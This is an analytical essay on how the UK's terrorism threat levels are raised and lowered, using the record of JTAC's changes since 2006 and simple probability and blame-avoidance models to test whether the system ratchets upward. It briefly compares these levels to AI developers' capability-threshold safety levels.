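# Lowering the Alert: De-escalation Rules and Ratcheting in Tiered Threat-Level Systems

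## How tiered threat levels work and what lowering one means

A tiered threat-level system ranks a danger on a short, fixed scale so that many separate organisations can base their precautions on one shared judgement. Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom all use such scales for terrorism. Their designers usually define each tier with some care but write little or nothing about how to lower the threat level, which in some systems stays high for years.

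On 30 April 2026, the UK raised its national terrorism threat level from Substantial to Severe, the second-highest of five levels. The government announced the change in *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), one day after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London. Besides the attack, the government cited a threat that had been rising for some time, driven by Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in the UK.

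For the level to come down again, analysts must formally judge that an attack has become "likely" instead of "highly likely". Neither the system's founding document of 2006 nor the current guidance gives a condition that would lead them to that judgement. The level did not fall quickly in 2026. The banner above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026), a news item of 22 September, gave it as Severe. Uniyal (2026) still quoted it as Severe on 18 November in *U.S. Embassies Issue Europe-Wide Terror Alert Ahead of Christmas*, although this is a post on a partisan American blog and therefore weaker evidence.

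### The UK ladder

The definitions in the table come from ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026), and the response levels come from ProtectUK's *Threat Levels*. ProtectUK is a police service that advises organisations on how to protect themselves against terrorism. A threat level is a published step on the scale, while a response level is the set of protective measures an organisation applies.

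| Threat level | Official definition | Response level | Protective measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | An attack is highly likely in the near future | Exceptional | Maximum, to meet specific threats |
| Severe | An attack is highly likely | Heightened | Additional and sustainable |
| Substantial | An attack is likely | Heightened | Additional and sustainable |
| Moderate | An attack is possible, but not likely | Normal | Routine |
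| Low | An attack is highly unlikely | Normal | Routine |

The definitions contain no numerical probabilities. An attack is "highly likely" at both of the top two levels, Severe and Critical, and the only difference is that at Critical it is expected soon. So a step down from Critical to Severe means that an attack no longer looks close, while a step down from Severe to Substantial means that an attack has become less likely.

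A likelihood also needs a period, because "highly likely this month" and "highly likely this decade" are very different forecasts. In its announcement of 30 April, the government defined Severe as meaning that an attack is highly likely "in the next six months", but ProtectUK's guidance of the following day gives no period, and neither does the government's own shorter notice, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026). With a six-month window, a critic can compare the forecast with events once the window closes. This is a weak test of any single forecast, since the police may have stopped the attack that analysts expected, but without a window the forecast can't be tested.

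The wording has also changed. In the UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006), which introduced the public system, Low meant that an attack was "unlikely", Substantial that it was "a strong possibility" and Critical that it was "expected imminently". The government reworded all three in July 2019, as Counter Terror Business reported at the time. In the same reform, it widened the published level from international terrorism to terrorism of every ideology, leaving only the threat within Northern Ireland from Northern Ireland-related groups on a separate scale. Severe has meant "highly likely" throughout, but the level now covers more kinds of terrorism, so more kinds of threat can make it high.

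### Who sets the level, and on what grounds

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which the government created in 2003 to analyse and assess international terrorism, sets the national threat level. Under the 2006 arrangements, it informs ministers of its decision. In the Home Office's *Security Update* (2021), the home secretary told Parliament that JTAC decides independently of ministers, so a home secretary who thought the level too high could not simply order it lowered. JTAC now also sets the Northern Ireland level, which MI5, the domestic security service, still set in 2022.

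JTAC weighs four factors, which the UK Government explained in 2006 and ProtectUK still lists:

- Available intelligence. Specific and reliable information about a plot is rare. Analysts mostly work from fragments, together with the current level of terrorist activity, events in other countries and earlier attacks.
- Terrorist capability: what the groups or individuals in question are able to do, by what method and on what scale.
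- Terrorist intentions, meaning their overall aims and the kinds of target they would consider.
- Timescale. Some attacks take years to plan and others come together quickly, so analysts without specific intelligence have to judge how close an attack might be.

The same factors apply to raising and lowering the level. The government publishes no weights or thresholds for them, so outsiders cannot work out which change in which factor would return the level to Substantial. The level also does not lapse after a fixed time, because threat levels "do not have any set expiry date", wording used in 2006 and still in the 2026 guidance. In 2021 the Home Office described constant monitoring plus a formal review every six months. If JTAC still keeps to that cycle, at least one formal review has taken place since April 2026 and left the level unchanged.

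The closest thing to a rule for lowering the threat level is the reasons the Home Office has given afterwards. When JTAC lowered the level from Severe to Substantial in February 2021, the reason given was that the momentum of attacks in Europe had fallen markedly since the previous autumn. Outsiders could have tracked that drop, but nobody had announced beforehand that it would count or how large it had to be.

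The Home Office's *Security Update* (2022) gives a different kind of reason for lowering the level. JTAC had raised it to Severe after two attacks in Britain, in October and November 2021. Three months later, it judged that the nature and scale of the threat were consistent with what they had been before the attacks. It lowered the level because it found that the attacks had not been signs of a lasting change, rather than because a danger had passed.

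That second argument would be harder to use now, because the government attributed the April 2026 rise to a trend that was under way before the Golders Green attack. If the attack alone had caused the rise, analysts could later conclude that it was an isolated event and return to the previous level. To lower the level on the reasoning given in April, JTAC would need to see the trend reverse or decide that it had overestimated the trend.

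### The assessment, the measures and the message

People commonly use "the alert" to refer to JTAC's judgement, the guards and barriers at a particular building, and what the government tells the public. Different bodies control these, and each can change without the others.

JTAC judges the threat level, but the organisations that apply protective measures decide what those measures are. ProtectUK's *threat level and building response plans* advises site operators to assess their site's particular risks, choose measures in advance for each of the three response levels, train and test staff on them, and review the site's response level regularly. Both the national threat level and the site's own vulnerabilities inform that choice. The heightened response level may therefore mean bag searches at one venue and extra patrols at another.

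Only two of the four steps in the table, between Moderate and Substantial and between Severe and Critical, coincide with a change of response level. Substantial and Severe are both Heightened, so a site that followed the table exactly would have changed nothing on 30 April 2026 and would change nothing on the day the level came down. The UK Government warned in 2006 that a new national level would not necessarily change the response level in any sector, and repeated this in its *NSM Stakeholder Menu of Tactical Options*, since withdrawn. The description of Heightened also includes the word "sustainable", which suggests that organisations were expected to stay at that level for a long time.

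Some measures do not depend on the threat level, so JTAC can lower it without affecting them. On the day the level rose, the government also announced £25 million of extra funding to protect Jewish communities, bringing the year's total to £58 million, and promised new powers against organisations backed by foreign states. It justified the funding by citing the stabbing and a series of arson attacks in London, and the powers by citing hostile activity on behalf of foreign states.

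Advice to the public changes least when the threat level changes. Before August 2006 the government did not publish the national level or explain how the system worked. When it began to do so, it explained that threat levels do not in themselves require any specific response from the public and are a tool for the police and security practitioners. In February 2022, when the level had just returned to Substantial, the official advice was to remain "alert, but not alarmed". The advice was the same in May 2026, when the level had just moved to Severe. When the Home Office announced the fall to Substantial in 2021, it immediately added that Substantial still indicates a high level of threat.

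A move from Severe to Substantial changes JTAC's estimate, but whether it changes anything else depends on what organisations have already written into their plans. Suppose one company's plan calls for extra guards "at Severe" and another's calls for them "at Heightened". When the level drops to Substantial, the first company sends the guards home and the second keeps them on. The official table supports the second company's reading, but each company decides for itself.

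Lowering is hard to study from outside because ProtectUK tells sites to keep their security measures secret, so as not to help anyone planning an attack. Even the sign that tells staff the current response level should hang where visitors cannot see it. This secrecy is sensible, but it means that researchers can date every change in the threat level to the day and still usually cannot find out whether sites changed their measures.

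### Terms for how a level moves

A *ratchet* is a tendency for a threat level to go up faster, or on weaker evidence, than it comes down. A system has a ratchet if it raises the level the day after one attack but lowers it only after a year of quiet. The quick rise in April 2026 is not enough to establish a ratchet, because JTAC also considered a longer trend. Only a full record of rises and falls can show whether lowering the level is systematically harder than raising it.

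The *floor* is the lowest level that a system has used in practice, even if its scale includes lower ones. The UK's floor is Substantial, because the national level has never gone below it since publication began in 2006. In the table, the Normal response level corresponds to the two unused levels, Low and Moderate. The response level corresponding to the national threat has therefore been above Normal for all twenty years, and measures officially described as "additional" have been the baseline.

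*Dwell time* is how long a system stays at one level before changing. The longest British dwell time was eleven and a half years. The level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Northern Ireland stood at Severe from its first publication in September 2010 until the reduction announced in MI5's *Threat level to Northern Ireland from Northern Ireland Related Terrorism lowered* (2022).

A *stand-down criterion* is a condition, written in advance, for lowering a level or lifting a measure. A hypothetical example is "Lower to Substantial if two formal reviews in a row find no growth in the number of active plots." The reasons the Home Office gave in 2021 and 2022 do not qualify, because it gave them after the level had been lowered.

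*Hysteresis* means setting the threshold for lowering an alert below the threshold for raising it, so that the alert does not switch repeatedly between levels. For example, a flood warning might go up when a river reaches 3 metres and come down only when the river has fallen to 2.5. This differs from a ratchet because the half-metre gap is deliberate and written down, and the warning does end at 2.5 metres. It can look like a ratchet to someone who sees only the dates, since the warning stays up after the water drops below 3 metres.

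A *sunset clause* ends a level, power or measure on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. For example, a Severe rating might lapse after ninety days unless JTAC renewed it. The renewal would be an *affirmative override*, a recorded decision that stops an automatic change of level. The published UK rules contain neither, so the level stays where it is if JTAC does nothing.

*Alert fatigue* is a loss of attention or response caused by too many warnings, or by one that never ends. For example, staff may stop noticing a "Heightened" sign that they have walked past for years.

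Some AI developers use similar ladders to set a model's safeguards according to its measured abilities. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a stated level of ability, called a *capability threshold*, the developer's rules call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its sets of safeguards *AI safety levels* (ASLs), which become stricter as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. JTAC estimates what hostile people may do and leaves the measures to each site, whereas an AI developer tests its own product and applies the safeguards itself. Lowering on these ladders is therefore a *relaxation*, meaning that the developer removes, weakens or narrows a safeguard that was in force.

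## Testing whether a system ratchets: the UK record since 2006

Testing a threat level for a ratchet requires the date of every change and, where officials gave one, the reason. The list for the UK's national level begins on 1 August 2006, when the government first published the level, and contains eighteen changes, all made by JTAC. The table shows each change, how many days the new level lasted and, for raises, what prompted them.

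| Date | Change | Days at new level | What set off the raise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Aug 2006 | Starts at Severe | 9 | |
| 10 Aug 2006 | Up to Critical | 3 | Arrests over a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners |
| 13 Aug 2006 | Down to Severe | 321 | |
| 30 Jun 2007 | Up to Critical | 4 | Attempted bombings at a London nightclub and Glasgow Airport |
| 4 Jul 2007 | Down to Severe | 747 | |
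| 20 Jul 2009 | Down to Substantial | 186 | |
| 22 Jan 2010 | Up to Severe | 535 | No single event |
| 11 Jul 2011 | Down to Substantial | 1,145 | |
| 29 Aug 2014 | Up to Severe | 998 | Possible attacks being planned in Syria and Iraq |
| 23 May 2017 | Up to Critical | 4 | Manchester Arena bombing, the day before |
| 27 May 2017 | Down to Severe | 111 | |
| 15 Sep 2017 | Up to Critical | 2 | Parsons Green train bombing, the same day |
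| 17 Sep 2017 | Down to Severe | 778 | |
| 4 Nov 2019 | Down to Substantial | 365 | |
| 3 Nov 2020 | Up to Severe | 93 | Vienna attack, the day before |
| 4 Feb 2021 | Down to Substantial | 284 | |
| 15 Nov 2021 | Up to Severe | 86 | Liverpool explosion, the day before, and an attack in October |
| 9 Feb 2022 | Down to Substantial | 1,541 | |
| 30 Apr 2026 | Up to Severe | 220 so far | Golders Green stabbing, the day before, and a longer rise in the threat |

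The day of a change counts towards the new level, and the count stops at 6 December 2026, for a total of 7,432 days. The level was Severe for 3,898 days (52%), Substantial for 3,521 (47%) and Critical for 13 (0.2%). It was never Moderate or Low. The last row assumes that JTAC has not changed the level since 18 November, when Uniyal quoted it as Severe. A change after that date would shift the shares by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

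In September 2010, the government also began publishing two threat levels for terrorism related to Northern Ireland, one for attacks in Northern Ireland and the other for attacks in Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales). MI5 set both on the same five-step scale.

| Where | From | Level | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Ireland | 24 Sep 2010 | Severe | 4,197 |
| Northern Ireland | 22 Mar 2022 | Substantial | 371 |
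| Northern Ireland | 28 Mar 2023 | Severe | 344 |
| Northern Ireland | 6 Mar 2024 | Substantial | 1,005 so far |
| Great Britain | 24 Sep 2010 | Substantial | 761 |
| Great Britain | 24 Oct 2012 | Moderate | 1,295 |
| Great Britain | 11 May 2016 | Substantial | 659 |
| Great Britain | 1 Mar 2018 | Moderate | 509 |

The Great Britain series ends on 23 July 2019, when Javid (2019), then home secretary, announced the reform that merged it into the national level. The Northern Ireland level was still Substantial in June 2026, according to an archived copy of the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies*.

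### Why counting the moves proves nothing

JTAC has raised the national level nine times and lowered it nine times. These equal counts do not show that the level comes down as readily as it goes up. If every move is a single step, the number of raises minus the number of reductions must equal the number of steps between the first level and the last. The UK level started at Severe and is at Severe now, so the difference had to be zero. On a five-level scale, it can never be more than four, however long the record.

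Comparing the number of raises with the number of reductions does not show whether the British system ratchets, because all eighteen of its moves were single steps. On a five-level scale, the two totals in a system that moves one step at a time can never differ by more than four, even if it goes up within an hour of any rumour and takes five years to come down. The count would be somewhat informative if moves skipped steps, because a system that jumped up two steps at once and came down one at a time would show more reductions than raises.

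The nine reductions refute the simplest complaint, that the level never falls. Testing for subtler ratcheting requires measuring how low the level goes, how long it stays at each step, how quickly it rises or falls in response to evidence, and what kind of evidence changes it.

### How low the level goes

Substantial may have been the national level's floor since before the published series began. RUSI's *Cautious confidence*, a July 2009 commentary from the London defence think tank, said that month's fall to Substantial took the level to its lowest for more than four years. The earlier low, in 2005, was also Substantial.

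A floor in the record could mean that JTAC is unwilling to go lower, or that an attack really was likely the whole time. A rough calculation indicates how rare attacks would have to be for Moderate to be accurate. It assumes that "likely" means a better than even chance within six months, the period the government attached to the level in April 2026, and that attacks come at random at a steady average rate of *r* a month. The chance of at least one attack in six months is then 1 − e^(−6*r*), which drops below one half only when attacks average less than one every 8.7 months.

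Britain was nowhere near that in the late 2010s, if foiled plots count. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Terrorism threat level lowered to Substantial* (2019), the police and their partners had thwarted 24 plots since March 2017, or about one every 40 days. Even if only one in six of those would otherwise have gone ahead, there would have been an attack every eight months, which still counts as "likely". JTAC has not published how it treats a plot that the police would probably stop, so this is only a plausibility check. It also covers less than three years, and there is no similar figure for the long periods at Substantial from 2011 to 2014 and from 2022 to 2026, when a move to Moderate would have been easiest to defend.

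The Great Britain series is the best evidence that the floor isn't built into the British system. MI5 lowered that level to Moderate in 2012, raised it in 2016 and lowered it again in 2018. The level was Moderate on 1,804 of the 3,224 days in the series, or 56%. British officials using the same five words were evidently able to announce that an attack was possible but not likely. The comparison is imperfect because a different body set that level, for a narrower threat that drew much less public attention. MI5 may have found it easier to lower the level because few people were watching it.

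The 2019 merger also made a low threat level harder to reach. The chance of an attack from any source is at least as high as the chance from the most likely single source, and usually higher. If two unrelated threats each had a 40% chance of producing an attack in the next six months, each would separately be rated Moderate on the interpretation above, but the chance of an attack from at least one of them would be 1 − 0.6², or 64%, which is "likely". The Great Britain level was Moderate when the government merged it into the national one, and no published UK level has been below Substantial since.

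### How long the level stays at each step

The 52% share of time at Severe could reflect frequent rises, long stays, or both. Only the length of stay bears on a ratchet, so it is better to compare individual spells. Critical has always been followed by Severe, so it is reasonable to treat each unbroken run at Severe or Critical as one high spell.

The five finished high spells lasted 1,084, 535, 1,893, 93 and 86 days. The five spells at Substantial lasted 186, 1,145, 365, 284 and 1,541 days. The averages are 738 days for the high spells and 704 for the others, which is hardly a difference, though the medians are further apart at 535 and 365. Another way to compare the two lists is to pair every high spell with every spell at Substantial. The high one is longer in 11 of the 25 pairs, slightly less than half. (The first high spell is really a minimum, because the level was already at Severe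 when publication began. The present one is unfinished and left out.)

JTAC has been about as slow to leave Substantial as to leave Severe. This is evidence against a strong ratchet between those two levels, but it is far from disproving one. If the country was calm for most of the twenty years, spells of similar length at each would be a sign that the threat level stayed high for too long.

The averages also hide a sharp change. The national level was at Severe or Critical 72% of the time before the July 2019 reform, and has been 19% of the time since. JTAC lowered the level in November 2019 and reversed each of its next two raises in about three months. As late as October 2019, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the level was stuck, because two earlier high spells had lasted about three years and a year and a half, and the third had passed five years. The reform's wider scope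 can't explain the change, since adding more kinds of terrorism should push the level up, so either the threat or JTAC's practice changed.

A single spell, from August 2014 to November 2019, accounts for 48% of all the days at Severe or above. With so few spells, one decision taken two years earlier would have changed these figures considerably.

The most striking dwell time in the three series is Northern Ireland's 4,197 days at Severe, more than twice the longest national high spell. When it ended, *Northern Ireland-related Terrorism threat level lowered* (2022) quoted Brandon Lewis, the Northern Ireland secretary, crediting the police and MI5 with "hard won gains over the past decade". If the gains built up over a decade, the level did not reflect them until the end. It may have lagged behind events. Equally, the threat may have started far above the boundary between Severe and Substantial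 and taken ten years to fall to it, because gradual progress within a step isn't visible on a five-step scale.

RUSI reported in 2009 that the national levels contained unpublished tiers, which agencies and companies used to set their security. If such tiers existed throughout the period, the published series makes the system look more rigid than it was, because officials could have made several reductions while the published level stayed the same.

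MI5 was still able to change the Northern Ireland level after eleven and a half years without doing so, and after 2022 it changed the level much more often. It raised the level again in March 2023, about five weeks after gunmen shot the detective John Caldwell in Omagh, and lowered it 344 days later. CIR Magazine's *MI5 increases terrorism threat level in NI to 'severe'* quotes Chris Heaton-Harris, by then the Northern Ireland secretary, describing the level as subject to regular formal review.

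### How quickly the level follows the evidence

Seven of the nine increases in the national threat level came within a day of an attack or of arrests over a plot. The exceptions were in January 2010 and August 2014, when JTAC was responding to the wider threat. If reductions regularly trail the evidence by months, the system has the asymmetry people usually mean by a ratchet.

This asymmetry does not appear at Critical, the highest level. JTAC raised the level to Critical after the Manchester bombing because of the possibility of "a wider group of individuals linked to this attack", in the words of Theresa May, then prime minister, in MI5's *Threat level to the UK from international terrorism raised to CRITICAL* (2017). JTAC lowered it four days later, and May explained that police activity over the previous 24 hours had left 11 suspects in custody, as IBTimes UK reported. In September, JTAC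 lowered the level two days after the Parsons Green bombing, following what the home secretary called good progress by the police, according to MI5's *Threat level to the UK from international terrorism lowered to SEVERE* (2017). In the Manchester case, the reduction followed the evidence by about a day, a gap as short as for any of the raises.

Critical is a special case, though, because it often rests on a worry about particular people, which the police can resolve by arresting them. No arrest can show that the general threat has fallen from Severe ("highly likely") to Substantial ("likely"). JTAC's fastest reversal of a move from Substantial to Severe took 86 days.

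An unbiased analyst would also show some delay of that kind, because an attack raises the estimated danger at once, while quiet months lower it gradually. Suppose attacks come every two months on average in dangerous periods and every six in ordinary ones, and the analyst is unsure which period this is. An attack immediately triples the odds that the period is dangerous, because attacks are three times as frequent in dangerous periods. Each quiet month afterwards multiplies the odds by e^(−1/3), or about 0.72, because a month without an attack is only somewhat more probable in ordinary periods. The odds therefore take 3.3 quiet months, or about 100 days, to return to their starting level.

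The raises of 2020 and 2021 lasted 93 and 86 days. They are close to the calculated delay partly by luck, since a different attack rate would give a different delay, and nothing suggests that JTAC works this way. But the calculation does show that a three-month delay is not in itself a sign of bias. A system ratchets if it lowers the level later than an unbiased analyst would, and the analyst's timing depends on what happens while the level is raised.

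The benchmark is harder to satisfy for the three long high spells. Either fresh evidence of danger kept arriving, or JTAC kept waiting after the danger had faded. The 24 thwarted plots favour the first explanation for the last part of the 2014–2019 spell. There is little evidence either way for the spells that ended in 2009 and 2011, because the government did not say what had improved.

The one-day gap before most raises is also less informative than it looks, because it is measured from the attack and not from when the evidence first justified a raise. The level rose a day after the Golders Green stabbing, when JTAC completed a review, as Jarvis (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Home Affairs Committee in *UK National Threat Level*. But the government said the threat had been rising for some time. If that trend justified a Severe rating before the attack, JTAC raised the level late,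 which is the opposite of ratcheting, though outsiders can't tell how late.

### What kind of evidence moves the level

JTAC does not raise the level after every attack, which a list of raises and their triggers would not show. After two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby on a London street in May 2013, the level stayed at Substantial for another fifteen months. JTAC did not raise it from Severe to Critical after the Westminster attack of March 2017. In October 2021 a man murdered the MP David Amess, and JTAC kept the level at Substantial. It raised the level to Severe only after the Liverpool explosion the following month, a decision the government attributed to two incidents in a month (*UK terrorism threat level raised to SEVERE*, 2021).

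The January 2010 increase is the best candidate for one made on thin evidence. It reversed a reduction made only six months earlier. The Deccan Herald reported that Alan Johnson, then home secretary, denied it was a response to the failed bombing of an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day or to any other single incident. A senior security source told the press that officials knew of no new plot and no developments in an existing one. The source cited a series of events and intelligence from several continents, including some from Yemen.

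The August 2014 increase was similar in that Theresa May, by then home secretary, said there was no intelligence of an imminent attack, according to The Irish Times' *Britain raises terrorist threat level from substantial to severe*. Her statement was consistent with the definitions then in force, which required only that an attack be highly likely for Severe and reserved "imminently" for Critical. The government could also point to a trend of people leaving to fight abroad. Cameron, in *Threat level from international terrorism raised*, put the number who had gone from Britain to fight in Syria, and possibly Iraq, at 500 or more.

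JTAC has also lowered the level on the same kind of diffuse evidence it has used to raise it. It raised the level after the Vienna attack and lowered it three months later because, the Home Office explained, the momentum of attacks in Europe had dropped. In 2022 it lowered the level again, on a general judgement about the nature and scale of the threat.

The government gave little public explanation for the earlier reductions. A New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald noted that the July 2009 announcement gave no reasons, although Johnson had said in a television interview the day before that swine flu had overtaken terrorism as a threat to the country. Two years later, May (2011), in *Terrorism*, listed the standard factors of capability, intent and timescale without saying which of them had changed. Outsiders cannot compare the intelligence behind these reductions with the intelligence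 behind the raises, so they can neither confirm nor refute the charge that lowering the level takes stronger evidence than raising it.

### Which ratchet claim survives

The UK record lacks a public measure of the threat that is independent of the level itself. Officials release figures, but rarely the same ones twice. When the longest national high spell began, in August 2014, Cameron cited the fighters in Syria and a fivefold rise in Syria-related arrests. When it ended, in November 2019, Counter Terrorism Policing cited about 800 live investigations and the 24 thwarted plots. If the government had given the number of investigations on both dates, outsiders could at least have asked whether JTAC waited for the threat to fall below the point at which it had raised the level to Severe before lowering it again.

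Even then the answer would be rough, because the number of investigations depends partly on the number of investigators. RUSI noted in 2009 that MI5 was on course to double its 2001 staff by 2011. A larger service finds more plots, so its caseload can grow even when the danger hasn't changed.

The 2019 reform also weakens comparisons across the whole period. It reworded the definition of Substantial, so the level did not mean quite the same thing in 2011 as in 2022. The change in scope matters more, because the national level did not count extreme right-wing terrorism before 2019. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that such terrorism was driving the increased threat "in significant part", as reported in Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. Under the old rules, JTAC might have left the level at Substantial in April.

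Within those limits, the record supports some versions of the ratchet claim better than others. The claim that each alarm leaves the level permanently higher is false. JTAC has reversed eight of its nine national raises, returning the level to where it stood before, and the ninth is seven months old. The level has not drifted upwards either, as the country has spent far less time at Severe since 2019 than before.

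The threat level rose from Substantial to Severe faster than it came back down, measured from the event that prompted the raise. Going up typically took a day, and coming down took at least three months. This pattern does not hold for Critical. Any careful forecaster would show some of that gap, so the dates alone can't establish that JTAC was overcautious.

The best-supported claim is the modest one that the national level does not return to normal. It has not done so in twenty years, and the Great Britain series shows that British officials could use the lower levels when they judged the threat allowed it. It is still unclear whether the national floor reflects caution or real danger. The suspicion of caution is strongest for the high spells that ended in 2009 and 2011. JTAC had kept the level up for three years in the first case and a year and a half in the second, and the government gave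 no specific reason for lowering it either time.

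## Why levels go up more easily than they come down

A threat level may come down late because officials are too cautious, because calm takes longer to detect than danger, because an attack does far more harm than an unnecessary guard, because organisations hold on to what they gained in a crisis, or because politicians benefit from alarm. These explanations lead to different predictions about how long a level will stay up and what will bring it down, so the British record is evidence against some of them.

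### Quiet is slow evidence

The earlier estimate that an unbiased analyst needs about 100 quiet days to offset the effect of one attack on their assessment is one case of a general formula. The formula assumes that attacks occur at random, averaging H a year in a dangerous period and L a year in a calmer one.

As before, an attack multiplies the odds of the dangerous period by the ratio of the two rates, H/L. The chance of getting through t years without an attack is e^(−Ht) in a dangerous period and e^(−Lt) in a calmer one, so t quiet years multiply the odds by e^(−(H−L)t). The quiet has cancelled the attack when

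H/L × e^(−(H−L)t) = 1, or t = ln(H/L)/(H−L).

If attacks average 2 a year in a dangerous period and 0.5 a year in a calmer one, a single attack quadruples the odds that the current period is dangerous. Reversing that increase takes ln(4)/1.5 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months, without an attack. The level therefore goes up overnight and takes most of a year to come down, even though the calculation leaves out fear, blame and money. The wait may be longer, because even in a calmer period there is a 37% chance of another attack within those 11 months, and each new attack adds another 11.

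Rarer attacks make the wait longer. If the choice is between one attack in five years and one in twenty, the rates still differ by a factor of four, but the wait is nine years.

Protective measures have the same effect as rarity if the analyst counts only successful attacks. The more attacks the measures stop, the less the analyst can learn from a quiet period. If they stop half of all attacks, the analyst sees 1 attack a year in a dangerous period and 0.25 in a calmer one. The ratio hasn't changed, so a successful attack still quadruples the odds, but the difference between the rates has halved, so the wait doubles to about 22 months. If the measures stop nine attacks in ten, the wait is nine years.

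Counting foiled plots removes the extra delay, because the analyst again sees every attempt, at the original rates, and the wait returns to 11 months. This does not always bring the level down sooner, since a foiled plot quadruples the odds just as an attack does. But it lets the analyst treat a quiet period under heavy security as informative. The count still misses plots that investigators do not find. It also cannot include plots that the measures deter people from starting, and in that case the quiet might end when the measures do.

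A decision JTAC made in May 2005, before the government made threat levels public, shows both the method and its second gap. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, reconstructed the decision. JTAC had raised the level in November 2003 on credible intelligence of a planned attack, and the authorities disrupted that plot and arrested those involved. A year later JTAC knew of no current credible plot, but it kept the level up because some people under early investigation were "likely" to be planning one, and it did the same at its quarterly review in February 2005. By May investigators had followed up the worrying leads and discounted them, and JTAC lowered the level to Substantial.

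JTAC lowered the level six months after first noting that it had no credible plot in view. A closed investigation is much quicker evidence of calm than years without an attack, so JTAC did not wait that long. But it had kept the level up on weaker evidence than it had used to raise it. JTAC acknowledged in its own report that since August 2004 the level had rested on concerns that attack planning "might" be going on. By the definition used here, that is a ratchet, although a mild one that JTAC corrected itself.

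Six weeks after the reduction, on 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked London's transport network. MI5 had come across two of them on the edges of other investigations but had not identified them. It had also believed that arrests in 2004 had reduced the terrorists' capability, but its director general later told the committee that this was wrong.

### What the measures cost and what an attack costs

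Even a perfect estimate of the odds doesn't settle whether the extra guards should stay. Let p be the chance of an attack in the next six months without them, D the loss an attack would cause, C the cost of six months of guarding, and s the share of attacks that guarding stops. On average the guards save s × p × D, so they are worth paying for when

p > C/(s × D).

Suppose guarding costs £40 million and stops half of attacks, and an attack would cause £200 million of damage. The threshold is 40/(0.5 × 200), or 40%. With the two rates used above, the chance of at least one attack in six months is 63% in a dangerous period and 22% in a calmer one, so the guards should be on duty only in the dangerous period. If an attack would cause £1 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 8% and the guards should be on duty in both periods. A permanently raised response level can therefore be correct if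 the potential loss is large enough.

The formula only partly supports the common explanation for slow lowering, which is that a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. A large D lowers the threshold equally for raising and lowering the level, so an organisation following the formula would put guards on early and take them off promptly once p fell below that threshold. Unequal losses therefore explain a lot of time spent on alert, but not why a level goes up at one probability and comes down at a lower one.

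They also apply only to the response level. The UK threat level is supposed to be an estimate of how likely an attack is, regardless of the consequences of being wrong. If an analyst believes an attack is "likely" but reports "highly likely" because a mistake would have serious consequences, every site operator will put a false estimate into the formula.

### The official's own costs

The people who decide do not bear C and D in proportion. When a level stays up for an unnecessary year, site operators pay for the guards and nobody holds an inquiry. When an attack follows a reduction, somebody does. Suppose an official feels the full loss from an attack, as blame, but only a tenth of the cost of guarding. The official's threshold is a tenth of society's, or 4% in the first example. Even a calmer period carries a 22% chance of attack, so this official never stands the guards down, however long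 the quiet lasts. (An AI company has the reverse incentive, since it pays for its own safeguards and earns money from the product they restrict.)

That explains a floor, but slow lowering also requires assuming that blame depends on what the official did last. An official who never raised the level can plead that nobody saw the attack coming, while one who lowered it has left a signed and dated record of the decision. If officials expect twice as much blame for an attack after lowering the level as after never raising it, one who would raise it at 40% will lower it only below 20%, which never happens in the example. The result looks like hysteresis, but nobody has chosen the size of the gap between the two thresholds or written it down.

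The general idea comes from *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argued that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Analysts at JTAC don't stand for election, but Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) apply the theory to officeholders generally, borrowing Christopher Hood's division of people into "blame makers" and "blame takers". There is also some evidence that civil servants get blame without matching credit. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible only when the results were poor.

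None of that work is about alert levels. The usual evidence on those comes from the United States, which introduced a five-colour terrorism scale in 2002 and in almost seven years never lowered it below yellow, the middle colour. Chris Battle, in a commentary for Security Debrief, a homeland security forum, argued that no official would dare to announce a low level because the media would savage them if an attack followed. A government task force that reviewed the system also thought it was institutionally hard to lower the level. Battle's account is plausible, but it is an insider's opinion, and we can't tell from the colours alone whether officials were afraid to lower the level or the threat never fell far enough.

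In Britain, JTAC has twice lowered a threat level shortly before an attack, first in 2005. In its May report that year, JTAC cautioned that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". After someone leaked the report to the New York Times, that line got little coverage, and the press speculated that the agencies had seen no danger only weeks before the bombings. The Intelligence and Security Committee devoted a section of its own report to whether the reduction was justified.

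The committee then cleared JTAC, finding the decision not unreasonable on the intelligence available. It even suggested that Substantial might have been higher than that intelligence warranted. It also found that the reduction was unlikely to have made any difference to the attack, because the separate levels for transport and other sectors had not changed, the police had not changed their deployments, and the transport industries had not heard about the new national level. JTAC therefore had to account for a reduction that had altered no one's precautions. This is a clear example of blame attaching to the act of lowering a level, although the inquiry treated the decision fairly.

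In the second case, JTAC lowered the level from Critical to Severe on 27 May 2017, and on 3 June three men attacked London Bridge. The press asked whether the reduction had been a mistake. JTAC did not go back to Critical until September, and then lowered the level again after two days. If fear of blame controlled JTAC's decisions, it should have stayed at Critical longer in September.

Part of the explanation may be that ministers do not set the level. Weaver lists "passing the buck" among the ways politicians avoid blame, along with giving up discretion that could have brought them credit. Leaving the level to JTAC fits that description, whatever the original reason for it, and means that the public can't name the people who decide. Outsiders can't tell how much blame those analysts expect from their superiors.

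Officials may also overestimate the danger to themselves in lowering a level. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found in experiments that the public thought better of a leader who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflected it. However, they studied behaviour after a crisis, and they still concluded that leaders do best to avoid crises altogether. Officials who keep a level up are following the same reasoning.

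### What organisations keep after a crisis

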